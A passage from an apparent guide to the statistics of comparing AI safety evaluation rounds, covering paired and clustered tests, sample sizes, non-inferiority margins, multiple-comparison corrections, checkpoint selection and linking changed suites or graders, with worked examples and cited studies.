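The number of changed results doesn't reliably show whether a model has degraded. One quantized model's results differed from the original's on 8.7% of questions, with 1,095 results worse and 1,106 better. Another's differed on 9.0%, with 1,241 worse and 1,042 better. Only the second model had clearly degraded.

### When the prompts come in families

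McNemar's test and the paired standard error above both assume that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts instead form 50 families of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 between the paired differences, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error then grows by a factor of √1.9, or 1.38, to 1.16 points. The p-value rises to about 0.09 and the interval becomes −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the improvement is no longer statistically significant.

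The clustered standard error of the change depends on the correlation between differences, which can be much smaller than the correlation between failures. If all ten prompts in a family fail in both rounds, the failures are strongly correlated but every difference is zero. The tester can calculate this standard error by putting the differences into the clustered formula for a single rate.

A sign-flip permutation test makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the data:

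1. Calculate the difference between the rounds on each prompt.
2. If the models are interchangeable, the labels A and B on a prompt's two results are arbitrary. Swap them at random, which flips the sign of that prompt's difference, and do this for all the prompts.
3. Calculate the average difference after the swaps.
4. Repeat this *m* times and count the *k* repetitions where the average is at least as far from zero as the observed 2.0 points. The p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

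With one answer per prompt, flipping signs affects only the 18 discordant prompts, so the test gives the same result as the exact McNemar test, apart from simulation noise. If the prompts come in families, the tester should flip all the signs in a family together.

The tester can also get an interval with the bootstrap described earlier, drawing 50 whole families at random instead of 500 single results. Each family keeps all ten of its prompts and their results in both rounds. The tester repeats the draw 10,000 times, calculates the average difference each time, and takes the middle 95% of those averages as the interval.

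To compute a p-value, *evalci* subtracts the average observed difference from every difference, so that the resampled data have no true change, and then counts how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. Resampling the two rounds separately would break the pairs and bring back the larger standard error. The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few families, or when one or two families contain most of the discordant prompts.

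### Several answers per prompt

When each model answers each prompt several times, the tester should average the results for each prompt in each round and then take the difference between the two averages. If a model fails a prompt on three of five tries in round A and one of five in round B, the difference is 0.4.

Kübler and colleagues show what goes wrong if the tester instead treats every answer as a separate pair. If each model gave the same answer every time, collecting five answers per prompt would turn the split of 14 to 4 into 70 to 20. The exact p-value would drop from 0.03 to below one in a million without any new information.

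McNemar's test can't be used on fractions, but the permutation test and the family bootstrap can. Reducing each change to "better" or "worse" loses information, because a change from 0.9 to 0.1 then counts the same as one from 0.6 to 0.5. In one simulation with a small real degradation, Kübler and colleagues got a p-value of 0.007 from the fractions and 0.073 from the simplified results. If the suite's own counting rule gives one verdict per prompt, such as a failure for any unsafe answer in five, McNemar's test works on those verdicts.

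### How many prompts a comparison needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real change), the number of prompts is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²,

where δ is the true change and *V* is the variance that a single prompt contributes. For independent samples, *V* is *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B). For the same prompts it is ψ − δ², where ψ is the share of discordant prompts.

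| True change | Independent samples, prompts in each round | Same prompts, failures shared as in the running example | Same prompts, no new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 | 700 | 380 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,320 | 1,400 | 780 |

Independent samples also need a separate set of prompts for each round, so detecting the drop from 4% to 2% takes 2,280 different prompts instead of the 700 needed with pairing. The exact McNemar test needs somewhat more prompts than the table shows, and prompt families multiply the required number by the design effect. On a fixed suite of 500 prompts, the power to detect that drop rises from about 46% without pairing to about 66% with it, or to about 60% with the exact test.

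The smallest change a test can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.4 points for the running example. Detecting a change half that size takes four times as many prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the smallest detectable change on a set of only 35 harmful requests was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models.

A change of a given size is harder to detect when more prompts are discordant, because prompts that flip at random in both directions add noise without moving the average. Extra answers per prompt reduce that noise. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving work by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They had one model answer 12,032 questions ten times each, and found 5,604 on which it was always right or always wrong. Leaving those out removed almost half the work but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in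 two later comparisons. This is risky for a safety suite, because a new model may start to fail prompts that the old model always passed. Dropping prompts also changes the failure rate, so the shortened suite can't replace the full one for reporting.

Low power also distorts the significant results. With two independent sets of 500 prompts and rates near 4% and 2%, a gap must be at least about 2.1 points to be significant, so significant results tend to exaggerate a true gap of 2.0 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a similar case. In a small preliminary run covering seven traits, the score for one trait fell by about 18 points after harmful training. A retest of that trait with new questions found a fall of 12 points.

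### "No significant difference" and "no regression"

Suppose a later update of the model fails 12 of the 500 prompts, and the previous version failed 10. Five prompts were failed only by the previous version, seven only by the update, and five by both. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.77, so a developer might report no significant regression.

That sentence would also be true if the test were too weak to detect any change. The failure rate rose by 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.69, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.69, or about 1.5 points. The data are compatible with a rise from 2.0% to 3.5%.

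*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that a model refused 87% of harmful requests before extra training on correct medical advice and 79% after it. The study treats the change as within the noise, which is right for 35 requests. It would still be wrong to conclude that the training did no harm, especially as other researchers have found that training on harmless data can weaken refusals.

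A developer can use a non-inferiority test to check whether an update has caused a regression. The developer sets a margin in advance, the largest worsening it would still count as no regression, and the new model passes only if the upper bound on the worsening is below that margin. The update above passes with a 2-point margin and fails with a 1-point margin. With 500 prompts, the 1-point test would have been very hard to pass. Even if each round had ten failures, with five prompts changing from pass to fail and five from fail to pass, the upper bound would be 1.04 points.

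An equivalence test also limits the change in the other direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) declares a modified model equivalent to the original when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% because each side is tested at the 5% level. For the update, it runs from −0.7 to 1.5 points. A safety test usually doesn't need to show equivalence, because a lower failure rate is a problem only if the new model achieves it by refusing harmless requests.

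Some researchers report the tightest margin the data support instead of a verdict, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the update, that would be 1.5 points, which readers could compare with their own margin. The same study points out the opposite problem with ordinary significance tests, which is that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter will still be significant. If 20,000 prompts showed a rise of 0.3 points, with 2.4% discordant, the interval would be 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the new model would be significantly worse but still meet a 1-point margin.

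*SafeStart* applies the test to harmful requests. Some language models run only a few of their subnetworks for each word, and operators can speed them up by running even fewer. Potraghloo and colleagues found that running fewer made several models comply with more harmful requests, and they built a fix. On 889 new requests sent with an adversarial template, the compliance rates of three models with the fix were 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points higher than those of the original models. The first two models met a margin of 3 points, but the third did not because the upper bound on its increase was above 3 points.

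### Setting the margin

Researchers should base the margin on the harm that the extra failures would do. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires researchers to fix it before they see the data, as regulators require for drug trials. Potraghloo and colleagues specified the analysis of their 889 requests before generating any answers, but they had already chosen a 3-point margin after seeing results for two models.

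*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy, which it describes as the smallest margin a paired comparison there can show. Choosing a margin by what the suite can support may be reasonable for accuracy. But if a safety suite can support only a margin that would allow serious harm, the developer needs a larger suite or another kind of evidence.

One way to choose a margin is to convert it into a number of unsafe answers. A 1-point margin allows up to 10,000 more unsafe answers per million requests like those in the suite. A developer might accept that many more mild insults, but even 100 more answers with usable weapons instructions would be hard to defend. The choice also depends on how often the model already fails. Potraghloo and colleagues' 3-point margin applies to models that, on the study's main prompts, already complied with 24% to 47% of harmful requests under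 the same template. For a model that fails 2% of the time, a 3-point rise would more than double the failures.

Small margins require many prompts. If the true rate hasn't changed and 2.4% of prompts are discordant, a test needs about 1,480 prompts for an 80% chance of meeting a 1-point margin, and about 148,000 for a 0.1-point margin. Severe categories usually have fewer failures, and so fewer discordant prompts. They therefore need fewer prompts in total, but usually still more than people could write and check.

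For the worst harms, a developer can use a stricter rule and investigate every prompt that passed before and fails now. The net change doesn't show how serious the new failures are. In the update above, the seven new failures could be weapons instructions and the five that disappeared could be insults. The developer can also sample many more answers to the prompts that failed, to learn whether each failure is a new weakness or an old one that by chance did not show up in the earlier round.

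A margin also needs a fixed reference point. If each of five updates raises the failure rate by 0.8 points, each could meet a 1-point margin against its predecessor while the failure rate rises by 4 points overall. Also comparing each update with the same older model would reveal the cumulative increase.

### Running the same model twice

All of these tests can go wrong, for example if the run settings change without anyone noticing. A simple check is to run a null test, which applies the same method to two runs of one model on the same prompts. It should find a significant difference about 5% of the time.

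*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* did this for 40 versions of its models. On questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, the 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. It excluded zero in one case on questions about accepting human oversight and in none on harmful requests. Forty comparisons can reveal only a badly broken method, because two false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 17%.

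Control runs also show how much scores can differ when the model hasn't changed. Potraghloo and colleagues ran seven unmodified models four more times with the prompts in a different order. Although the models always picked the most likely next word, compliance with harmful requests moved by as much as 2.75 points on 472 prompts, close to the 3-point margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. If the old and new models run on different servers, the tester should therefore run a control on both.

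A control that compares two runs of the same model can't detect every error. If the grader always misses the same kind of unsafe answer, it will miss it in both runs. The control also can't reveal that the tester ignored prompt families when calculating the standard error. When one model answers the same prompts twice, the differences are due to chance and don't cluster by family, so the ordinary paired standard error is correct. A change of model may affect whole families at once, and the same formula then gives a standard error that is too small.

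A control does not show that the test would detect a real change, since a grader that passed every answer would also find no difference. Testers can check this by running the test on a model known to be worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* trained a model entirely on harmful medical advice, and the model's score on the questions about power and resources fell by 12 points, with an interval of 8 to 17. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* used two shortcuts that had lowered quality in earlier tests. It detected both losses and ranked them correctly, although the predictions of their size were off by about a factor of two.

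## Comparing many categories, models and rounds at once

The tests so far compare two rounds on one failure rate. A typical system card covers a dozen harm categories and several models, and labels some of the changes significant. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one in all 12 categories, and the developer tests each category at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^12, or 54%, so the chance of at least one is 46%.

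### Two significant improvements

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI writes that the model generally performs on par with GPT-5.2 on the hard prompts, with statistically significant improvements on illicit non-violent activity and self-harm. OpenAI does not state alongside this claim how many tests it ran, how many prompts each category contained or whether it corrected for the number of tests. A reader would need this information to weigh the claim.

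The chance of seeing false improvements depends heavily on the number of tests. Half of all false alarms point to an improvement, so each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a false one. With 12 tests and no real change, two or more false improvements would appear only 3.5% of the time, so OpenAI's two improvements are unlikely to both be luck, though one might be. If OpenAI picked them out of 30 tests, that chance would rise to 17%.

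The number of prompts determines how large a change must be to count as significant. With 500 prompts spread over 12 categories, each category has about 42. If the developer divides the 5% level by 12 to allow for the number of tests, at least nine of those 42 prompts must change result, all in the same direction, for the exact McNemar test to give a significant result. That is a change of 21 percentage points in the category's pass rate.

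### Two ways to correct

Dividing the level by the number of tests is called the Bonferroni correction. Holm's procedure and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure are less strict. Here they are applied to 12 invented p-values, of which seven are above 0.05:

| Category | Change | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Better | 0.001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Harassment | Better | 0.0044 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
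| Weapons | Worse | 0.014 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| Hate | Better | 0.016 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| Self-harm | Worse | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |

Holm's procedure works down the list:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only those before it are significant.

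Fraud and harassment pass. Weapons fails, so the procedure stops there with two significant changes. (Bonferroni would have kept only fraud.)

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same sorted list:

1. Compare the *i*-th smallest p-value with *i* × 0.05/12.
2. Find the last p-value on the list that is at or below its limit.
3. Count that one and all smaller ones as significant.

Hate is the last category whose p-value is within its limit, so four changes are significant. The change for weapons is one of them, even though its p-value is above its own limit.

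Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are related. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the changes it flags, at or below 5% if the tests are independent.

Some studies publish adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted value of the *i*-th smallest p-value as the minimum of *p*₍*ⱼ*₎ × *M*/*j* over all *j* ≥ *i*, where *M* is the number of tests. For weapons, the adjusted value is 0.048 under Benjamini-Hochberg and 0.14 under Holm.

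The choice between the Benjamini-Hochberg and Holm corrections can determine whether any result is statistically significant. *ProactBench* (2026) applied both to 36 tests of whether models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In one group of six tests, three were significant under Benjamini-Hochberg and none under Holm.

### Release decisions and searches for problems

Holm's procedure suits a release decision that rests on claimed improvements, because one false claim could mislead the people who rely on it. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an exploratory search for problems, where some false alarms are acceptable in return for finding more real effects. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it for this kind of exploratory work.

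In the invented list, Holm's procedure would not flag the weapons regression. Checking a false regression would take the developer some hours of reading answers and rerunning prompts, but missing a real one would mean shipping a model that gives more help with weapons. The US drug regulator, the FDA, weighs these errors similarly in its 1998 guidance, advising that missing a real difference in safety data is usually a greater concern than a false alarm. It describes p-values as a way to flag differences that deserve attention, and prefers confidence intervals for showing that a drug is not unacceptably worse.

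By that standard, the GPT-5.4 card dismisses some regressions too quickly. OpenAI writes that minor regressions on erotic content in its image tests "had low statistical significance", but an upper bound on how much the results could have worsened would have been more informative.

A developer can require the new model to pass a separate non-inferiority test in each severe category. This rule needs no correction for the number of categories, because a model that is unacceptably worse in one category must still pass that category's test to be approved, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. However, good models often fail. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of 12 independent tests, it passes them all only 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance overall, it would need about a 98% chance on each test, which takes many more prompts.

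### Several models on one suite

The number of comparisons grows faster with models than with categories, because *K* models form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Without correction, at least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would give 26%, but these tests are not independent because each model appears in three pairs. A Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to about 4%.

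Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, with a repeated-measures analysis of variance. It splits the score of model *m* on question *i* into four parts:

*s*ᵢₘ = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ.

μ is the overall average, αₘ is how much better or worse the model is than average, δᵢ is how easy the question is for all models and γᵢₘ is what remains. The test statistic *F* divides the variation between models by the remaining variation, after adjusting both for the number of models and questions. Differences in difficulty go into δᵢ, so they don't obscure differences between models. With two models, the test is the same as a paired t-test.

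Mandujano Reyes applied it to six small open models with accuracies between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 knowledge questions. *F* was 4.45 (p = 0.0005), compared with 2.90 (p = 0.013) for an analysis that ignored which question each answer belonged to. A significant *F* shows only that some models differ, so finding which ones requires testing pairs of models and correcting for multiple comparisons. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after Holm or Bonferroni correction.

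A mixed-effects model extends this to questions grouped by subject. It adds random effects for the subject and for each question within it. Leaving out the question effect loses the benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes first fitted the model without that effect, and the standard error of a difference between two LLMs was 1.57 points, compared with 1.30 for the full version. The full version detected two of the three significant pairs and narrowly missed the third, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

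This statistical model assumes that the gap between two language models is the same in every subject, apart from noise. In a safety suite, one language model may be much worse than another on weapons but slightly better on fraud. The standard error is then too small for conclusions about other topics, unless the tester adds a random effect for each combination of language model and topic. Mandujano Reyes also treats the analysis of variance as an approximation for pass-or-fail results and recommends checking it with a Friedman test, which uses ranks, or a logistic mixed model. The approximation is likely to be worst when failures are rare.

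### Ranks need their own intervals

An interval for a model's failure rate does not show how uncertain its rank is. With a margin of one percentage point, the model's rank may be clear if the other models' failure rates are far from its own, but its plausible ranks may span ten places if they are close.

*evalci* tests the ranking of nine models by their published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models are not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. The Holm correction covers all 36 pairs because the ranking compares every model with every other. Only total scores were public, so the tests are unpaired, and paired tests might have found more of these gaps significant.

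*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) turns such tests into an interval for each model's rank. After a Holm correction, the tester counts how many models are significantly better than the given model and how many are significantly worse. If model C is one of five models, and one is significantly better than C and one is significantly worse, the interval for C's rank runs from second to fourth.

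Resampling the results and recording each model's rank every time gives unreliable rank intervals when models are tied, which is likely on saturated safety suites. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini found that these bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks of tied models only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on Holm's procedure.

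The width of a rank interval also depends on what the tester treats as the independent unit. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly distinguishable when each answer counted as a unit, but when each subject counted as one, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. A tester who wants a safety ranking to hold for new kinds of harm should likewise treat topics as the units.

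These intervals are valid for one model chosen in advance. A developer who looks at the table and then advertises whichever model ranked first needs wider simultaneous intervals, which hold for all the models together.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Romano-Wolf correction for small suites with at least 30 items. The correction resamples all the models' results together to account for how the tests are related, so it loses less power than Holm when many comparisons overlap. Arawjo's software also groups models it can't distinguish into rank bands, which are easier to read than a list of intervals.

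### Small categories and partial pooling

If each of 12 categories had 40 prompts and a true failure rate of 4%, the worst category would still record nearly four failures on average, or about 10%. Common confidence intervals can understate this noise. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals for paired pass-or-fail results were too narrow even with 100 items.

The hierarchical models described earlier reduce this exaggeration through partial pooling, which moves each category's estimated rate towards the overall average. If the categories' true failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 48, four failures in 40 prompts give an estimate of 6.7% instead of 10%.

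The same adjustment can hide a category with a high failure rate. Eight failures in 40 prompts give a raw rate of 20%, and a category with a true rate of 4% would produce that many only about once in 6,000 rounds. The pooled estimate is 11.1%, so a developer with a 15% limit would pass the model. The beta distribution gives such a high rate very little prior probability, and 40 prompts are too few to outweigh that.

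A distribution with heavier tails allows for an occasional extreme category and pulls it less towards the average. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates would let readers see how far pooling moved each category. Severe categories are better left out of the pooling.

### Testing one checkpoint after another

During training, a developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints and may run the safety suite on each one. If no checkpoint is safer than the old model, each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. A developer who tests up to 20 checkpoints and stops at the first good result would find one about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The figure is somewhat lower when the developer compares every checkpoint with the same results from the old model.

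Picking the checkpoint with the fewest failures also exaggerates its safety, because of regression to the mean. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a 4% chance of failing any given prompt in a 500-prompt suite. The best would record about 12 failures on average, which looks like a large improvement on round A's 20. On a fresh run, it would average 20. The exaggeration is smaller if the checkpoints tend to fail the same prompts.

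A developer can solve this problem with a held-out suite, choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its failure rate on another set that played no part in the choice. Splitting 500 prompts in half raises the standard error at a 4% failure rate from 0.88 to 1.24 percentage points. An outside body can also keep the second set. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards agency announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers can't access. But if a developer keeps changing the model until it does well on the held-out suite, that suite is no longer held out, because it has become part of development.

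Fixing a plan in advance limits the choices a developer can make after seeing the results. The plan should name the checkpoint or the rule for choosing it, the main failure rate, the severe categories and the correction for multiple comparisons. In its guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to put such corrections in their analysis plans, and notes that choosing one main outcome can make some of them unnecessary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers who adjust a test over successive runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. That advice is for capability tests, but the same record would show readers how many attempts preceded a published safety score.

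A sequential test lets the tester look at the results as often as they like. For a single checkpoint and the old model, one version works like this, with the prompts in random order:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Each time only the old model fails a prompt, multiply the score by 1.5. Each time only the new model fails, multiply it by 0.5. Ignore prompts with the same result for both models.
3. Declare an improvement if the score ever reaches 20.

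If the new model is no better, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% even if the tester checks after every prompt.

Being able to stop early reduces the test's power somewhat. With 14 prompts that fail only in round A and four that fail only in round B, the final score is 1.5^14 × 0.5^4, or 18.2, just short of 20. It could have passed 20 earlier if the four new failures came late. The ordinary one-sided test, which allows a single look at the end, gives a p-value of 0.015 on the same counts.

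Each further checkpoint adds a comparison, which needs its own share of the 5%. A developer who doesn't know how many checkpoints there will be can test the first at 2.5%, the second at 1.25% and so on, halving the level each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth checkpoint is then tested at about 0.005%, so it makes sense to test only checkpoints that are serious candidates for release.

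## Comparing rounds when the prompts or the grader have changed

The tests described so far assume that both rounds used the same grader and the same or equivalent prompts. Developers often change both between releases, because old suites saturate, policies change and graders improve.

Suppose an old model passed 98.5% of a suite of 1,000 prompts. The developer then writes a harder suite of 1,000 prompts, adopts a stricter grader and reports 96.0% for its new model. The pass rate is 2.5 points lower, and an unpaired test on the 15 and 40 failures gives a p-value of about 0.0006. But when the developer runs the old model on the new suite with the new grader, it scores 94.0%, which is 2 points below the new model.

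| | Old suite, old grader | New suite, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| New model | Not run | 96.0% |

The apparent loss of 2.5 points is really a gain of 2.0. The published difference is the sum of a change in the model and a change in the test:

96.0 − 98.5 = (96.0 − 94.0) + (94.0 − 98.5) = 2.0 − 4.5 = −2.5.

A reader who has only the 98.5% and 96.0% pass rates can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the test. If the old model had scored 97.0% on the new test, the new model would be 1.0 point worse. If it had scored 90.0%, the new model would be 6.0 points better. The p-value for the two published rates is 0.0006 either way. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the 2.5-point difference, but it wouldn't show how the old model does on the new test.

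The 2.0-point gain has an interval of 0.1 to 3.9 points when the 60 and 40 failures are compared as independent samples. If both models fail on 30 of the same prompts, the paired interval is 0.8 to 3.2 points. The size of the gain also depends on the suite. Under the item response model, if prompts within each suite are equally difficult, the same improvement would raise the pass rate on the old suite by only about 0.5 points.

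The developer can divide the 4.5 points between the prompts and the grader by having the old grader label the old model's answers to the new prompts. If the old grader passes 95.5% of them, the harder prompts account for 3.0 points and the stricter grader for 1.5.

### Ways to link two rounds

There are several ways to put results from different tests on a common footing:

| Design | Main assumption | Main cost |
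|---|---|---|
| Rerun the old model on the new suite | The old model is still available and has not changed | One more round |
| Regrade stored answers with the new grader | The prompts are comparable, and the grader is equally accurate on both models | Keeping every answer |
| Keep anchor prompts | The anchors have not leaked and still represent the suite | Keeping old prompts secret |
| Run both suites for one round | The relationship between the suites also holds for other models | Running and grading two suites |
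| Link through an item response model | The anchors keep their relative difficulty for new models | Answers from many models |
| Reweight the categories | Prompts within each category are equally hard in both suites | A larger margin of error |
| Score against reference models | A new suite changes every model's failure rate by the same factor | Running the reference models every round |

Rerunning the old model is usually the best choice, because both models are then scored on the same test and the paired methods apply. But if the developer built the new suite from prompts the old model had failed, the rerun will exaggerate the gain, for the reasons given earlier.

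The developer can regrade saved answers without access to the old model. Suppose the developer kept the 1,000 answers behind the score of 98.5%, and the new grader fails 27 of them, while the old grader failed 15. The old model's pass rate on the old suite is then 97.3% by the new standard. Regrading removes the effect of changing the grader but not of changing the prompts. People should also review the answers on which the graders disagree. If the old grader made mistakes, the old rate was wrong. If the developer has tightened the definition of unsafe, both rates may be right but measure different things.

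### Anchor prompts and overlapping suites

Anchor prompts stay unchanged, so the tester already has the old model's answers to them and can compare the two models prompt by prompt without running the old one again. The new grader should label both sets of answers.

A few anchors are not enough to detect small changes. In the example, the two models have different results on 40 of the 1,000 prompts in the new suite, so the paired standard error is 0.63 points. With 200 anchors and the same share of discordant prompts, it would be 1.4 points, and a gain of 2.0 points would not be significant. Anchors can also become less useful over time. If the developer has trained on them, the new model may improve only on the anchors. A tester can check for this by comparing the improvement on the anchors with the improvement on other prompts of the same kind, provided the old model has also answered those.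 Adding new anchors to each version helps because neighbouring versions then always share some recent prompts.

Running both suites for one round shows how their scores relate. If the new model in the example scored 99.0% on the old suite, the gap between the suites would be 4.5 points for the old model and 3.0 for the new one, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't convert old scores to new ones. The ratio of the odds is more stable, since both models' odds of passing are about four times as high on the old suite as on the new one. For an even older model that scored 90% on the old suite, subtracting 4.5 points would predict 85.5% on the new one, while dividing its odds by four would predict about 69%. Results from two similar models aren't enough to tell which prediction is right, so the overlapping round should include at least one much weaker model.

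A tester can use anchors to make this conversion with an item response model. The scale has no natural zero point, because only the gap between a model's safety and a prompt's difficulty affects the chance of passing. Suppose the anchors' average difficulty is −3.0 when the tester fits the item response model to the old data and −2.4 when fitting it to the new data. The tester subtracts 0.6 from every value on the new scale. A new model at 3.8 moves to 3.2, so its lead over an old model at 2.8 is 0.4 logits rather than 1.0. If one anchor's difficulty has shifted much more than the others', that anchor may have leaked, and the tester should investigate it before using it as a link.

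### Reweighting to a common mix

If only the mix of categories has changed, no new answers are needed. The tester chooses a weight *w* for each category *c* and calculates

Σ *w*_c × *p*_c

for both rounds, where *p*_c is the failure rate in the category. In the earlier example with fraud and harassment prompts, equal weights give 5.5% for the old model and 4.4% for the new one, which shows the improvement that the change of mix had hidden. If a category exists in only one suite, the tester has to leave it out of the comparison and report it separately.

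Giving a small category more weight makes the overall rate noisier. If the old suite had 400 fraud prompts and 100 harassment prompts, the standard error of the old model's rate would be 0.72 percentage points with the original mix and 1.52 with equal weights.

Reweighting can't correct for harder prompts within a category. If subtle requests for help with fraud replace blunt ones, the test has changed, even if fraud keeps the same share of the suite.

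### Scoring against reference models

Another approach is to run a few reference models in every round and report each new model's failure rate relative to theirs. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark that does this. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks, built it with researchers from companies and universities. The benchmark covers 12 hazard categories, and its official suite has 1,000 prompts for each.

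The reference score comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" models, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. The benchmark uses the higher of their two failure rates, both overall and for each hazard. A model's grade depends on its own failure rate divided by the reference rate, except for the top grade:

| Grade | Rule | Failure rates if the reference fails 2.0% | If the reference fails 1.0% |
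|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers violate the standard | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1.0% | Up to 0.5% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1.0% to 3.0% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate | 3.0% to 6.0% | 1.5% to 3.0% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 6.0% or more | 3.0% or more |

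If a new set of prompts doubles every model's failure rate, the ratios and most of the grades stay the same. But Ghosh and colleagues expect the best accessible models to improve, which will lower the reference failure rate and raise the standard. If the reference rate fell from 2.0% to 1.0%, a model that fails 2.0% of prompts would drop from Good to Fair. A buyer may want the grade to reflect the better options now available, but the drop doesn't show that the model became less safe. To track a model over several years, a tester would also need a fixed reference.

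MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and offers developers a separate practice suite, also with 12,000 prompts. Drawing both suites at random from the same collection is another way to link them, because random draws of this size should be almost equally difficult. For a model with a 2% failure rate, the standard error of the difference between its failure rates on the two suites would be about 0.18 percentage points if the prompts were independent. If a model does much better on the practice suite, its developer has probably tuned it to those prompts. MLCommons can also rotate reserve prompts into the official suite to check for this kind of tuning.

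### Errors in AILuminate's grades

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the automatic grader the largest source of error they have seen. The grader combines several language models, and MLCommons tuned it to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it also marks many safe answers as unsafe. They use the grader's error rates to calculate upper and lower limits for each score, and warn that these limits can span more than one grade. They argue that the grader's mistakes affect grades much less than scores, because the reference models' scores contain the same bias.

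That argument works for models close to the reference. For other models, false alarms pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference has a true failure rate of 2.0%, and the grader catches every unsafe answer but also flags 2% of safe ones. (These error rates are invented.)

- A model with a true rate of 0.5% has a true ratio of 0.25 and deserves Very Good. The recorded rates are 2.49% and 3.96%, so the recorded ratio is 0.63 and the grade is Good.
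- A model with a true rate of 7.0% has a true ratio of 3.5 and deserves Poor. Its recorded rate is 8.86%, so the recorded ratio is 2.2 and the grade is Fair.

This grader would flag about 2% of even a perfect model's answers, so no model could reach Excellent. Meeting the 0.1% limit requires a grader that flags at most one safe answer in a thousand.

Chance matters more for single hazards. If a model fails 10 of 1,000 prompts and the reference fails 20, the ratio is 0.5, which corresponds to a grade of Very Good. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.24 to 1.06, which extends well into the range for Good.

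### When the old model is gone or has changed

Developers sometimes retire an old model before an outside tester has built a new suite. The tester can still regrade the model's stored answers and compare results on the anchors. Another option is to use a bridge, a third model that was run on both suites. The tester adds the difference between the old model and the bridge on the old suite to the difference between the bridge and the new model on the new suite. The sum is less certain than either difference. For example, two differences with standard errors of 0.63 points give a sum with a standard error of 0.89 points. The differences should be in log-odds if the suites are not equally hard.

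An open-weight model makes a good bridge because the tester can keep a copy that nobody else can update or withdraw. The tester should also keep the software and run settings, since these can affect the model's answers.

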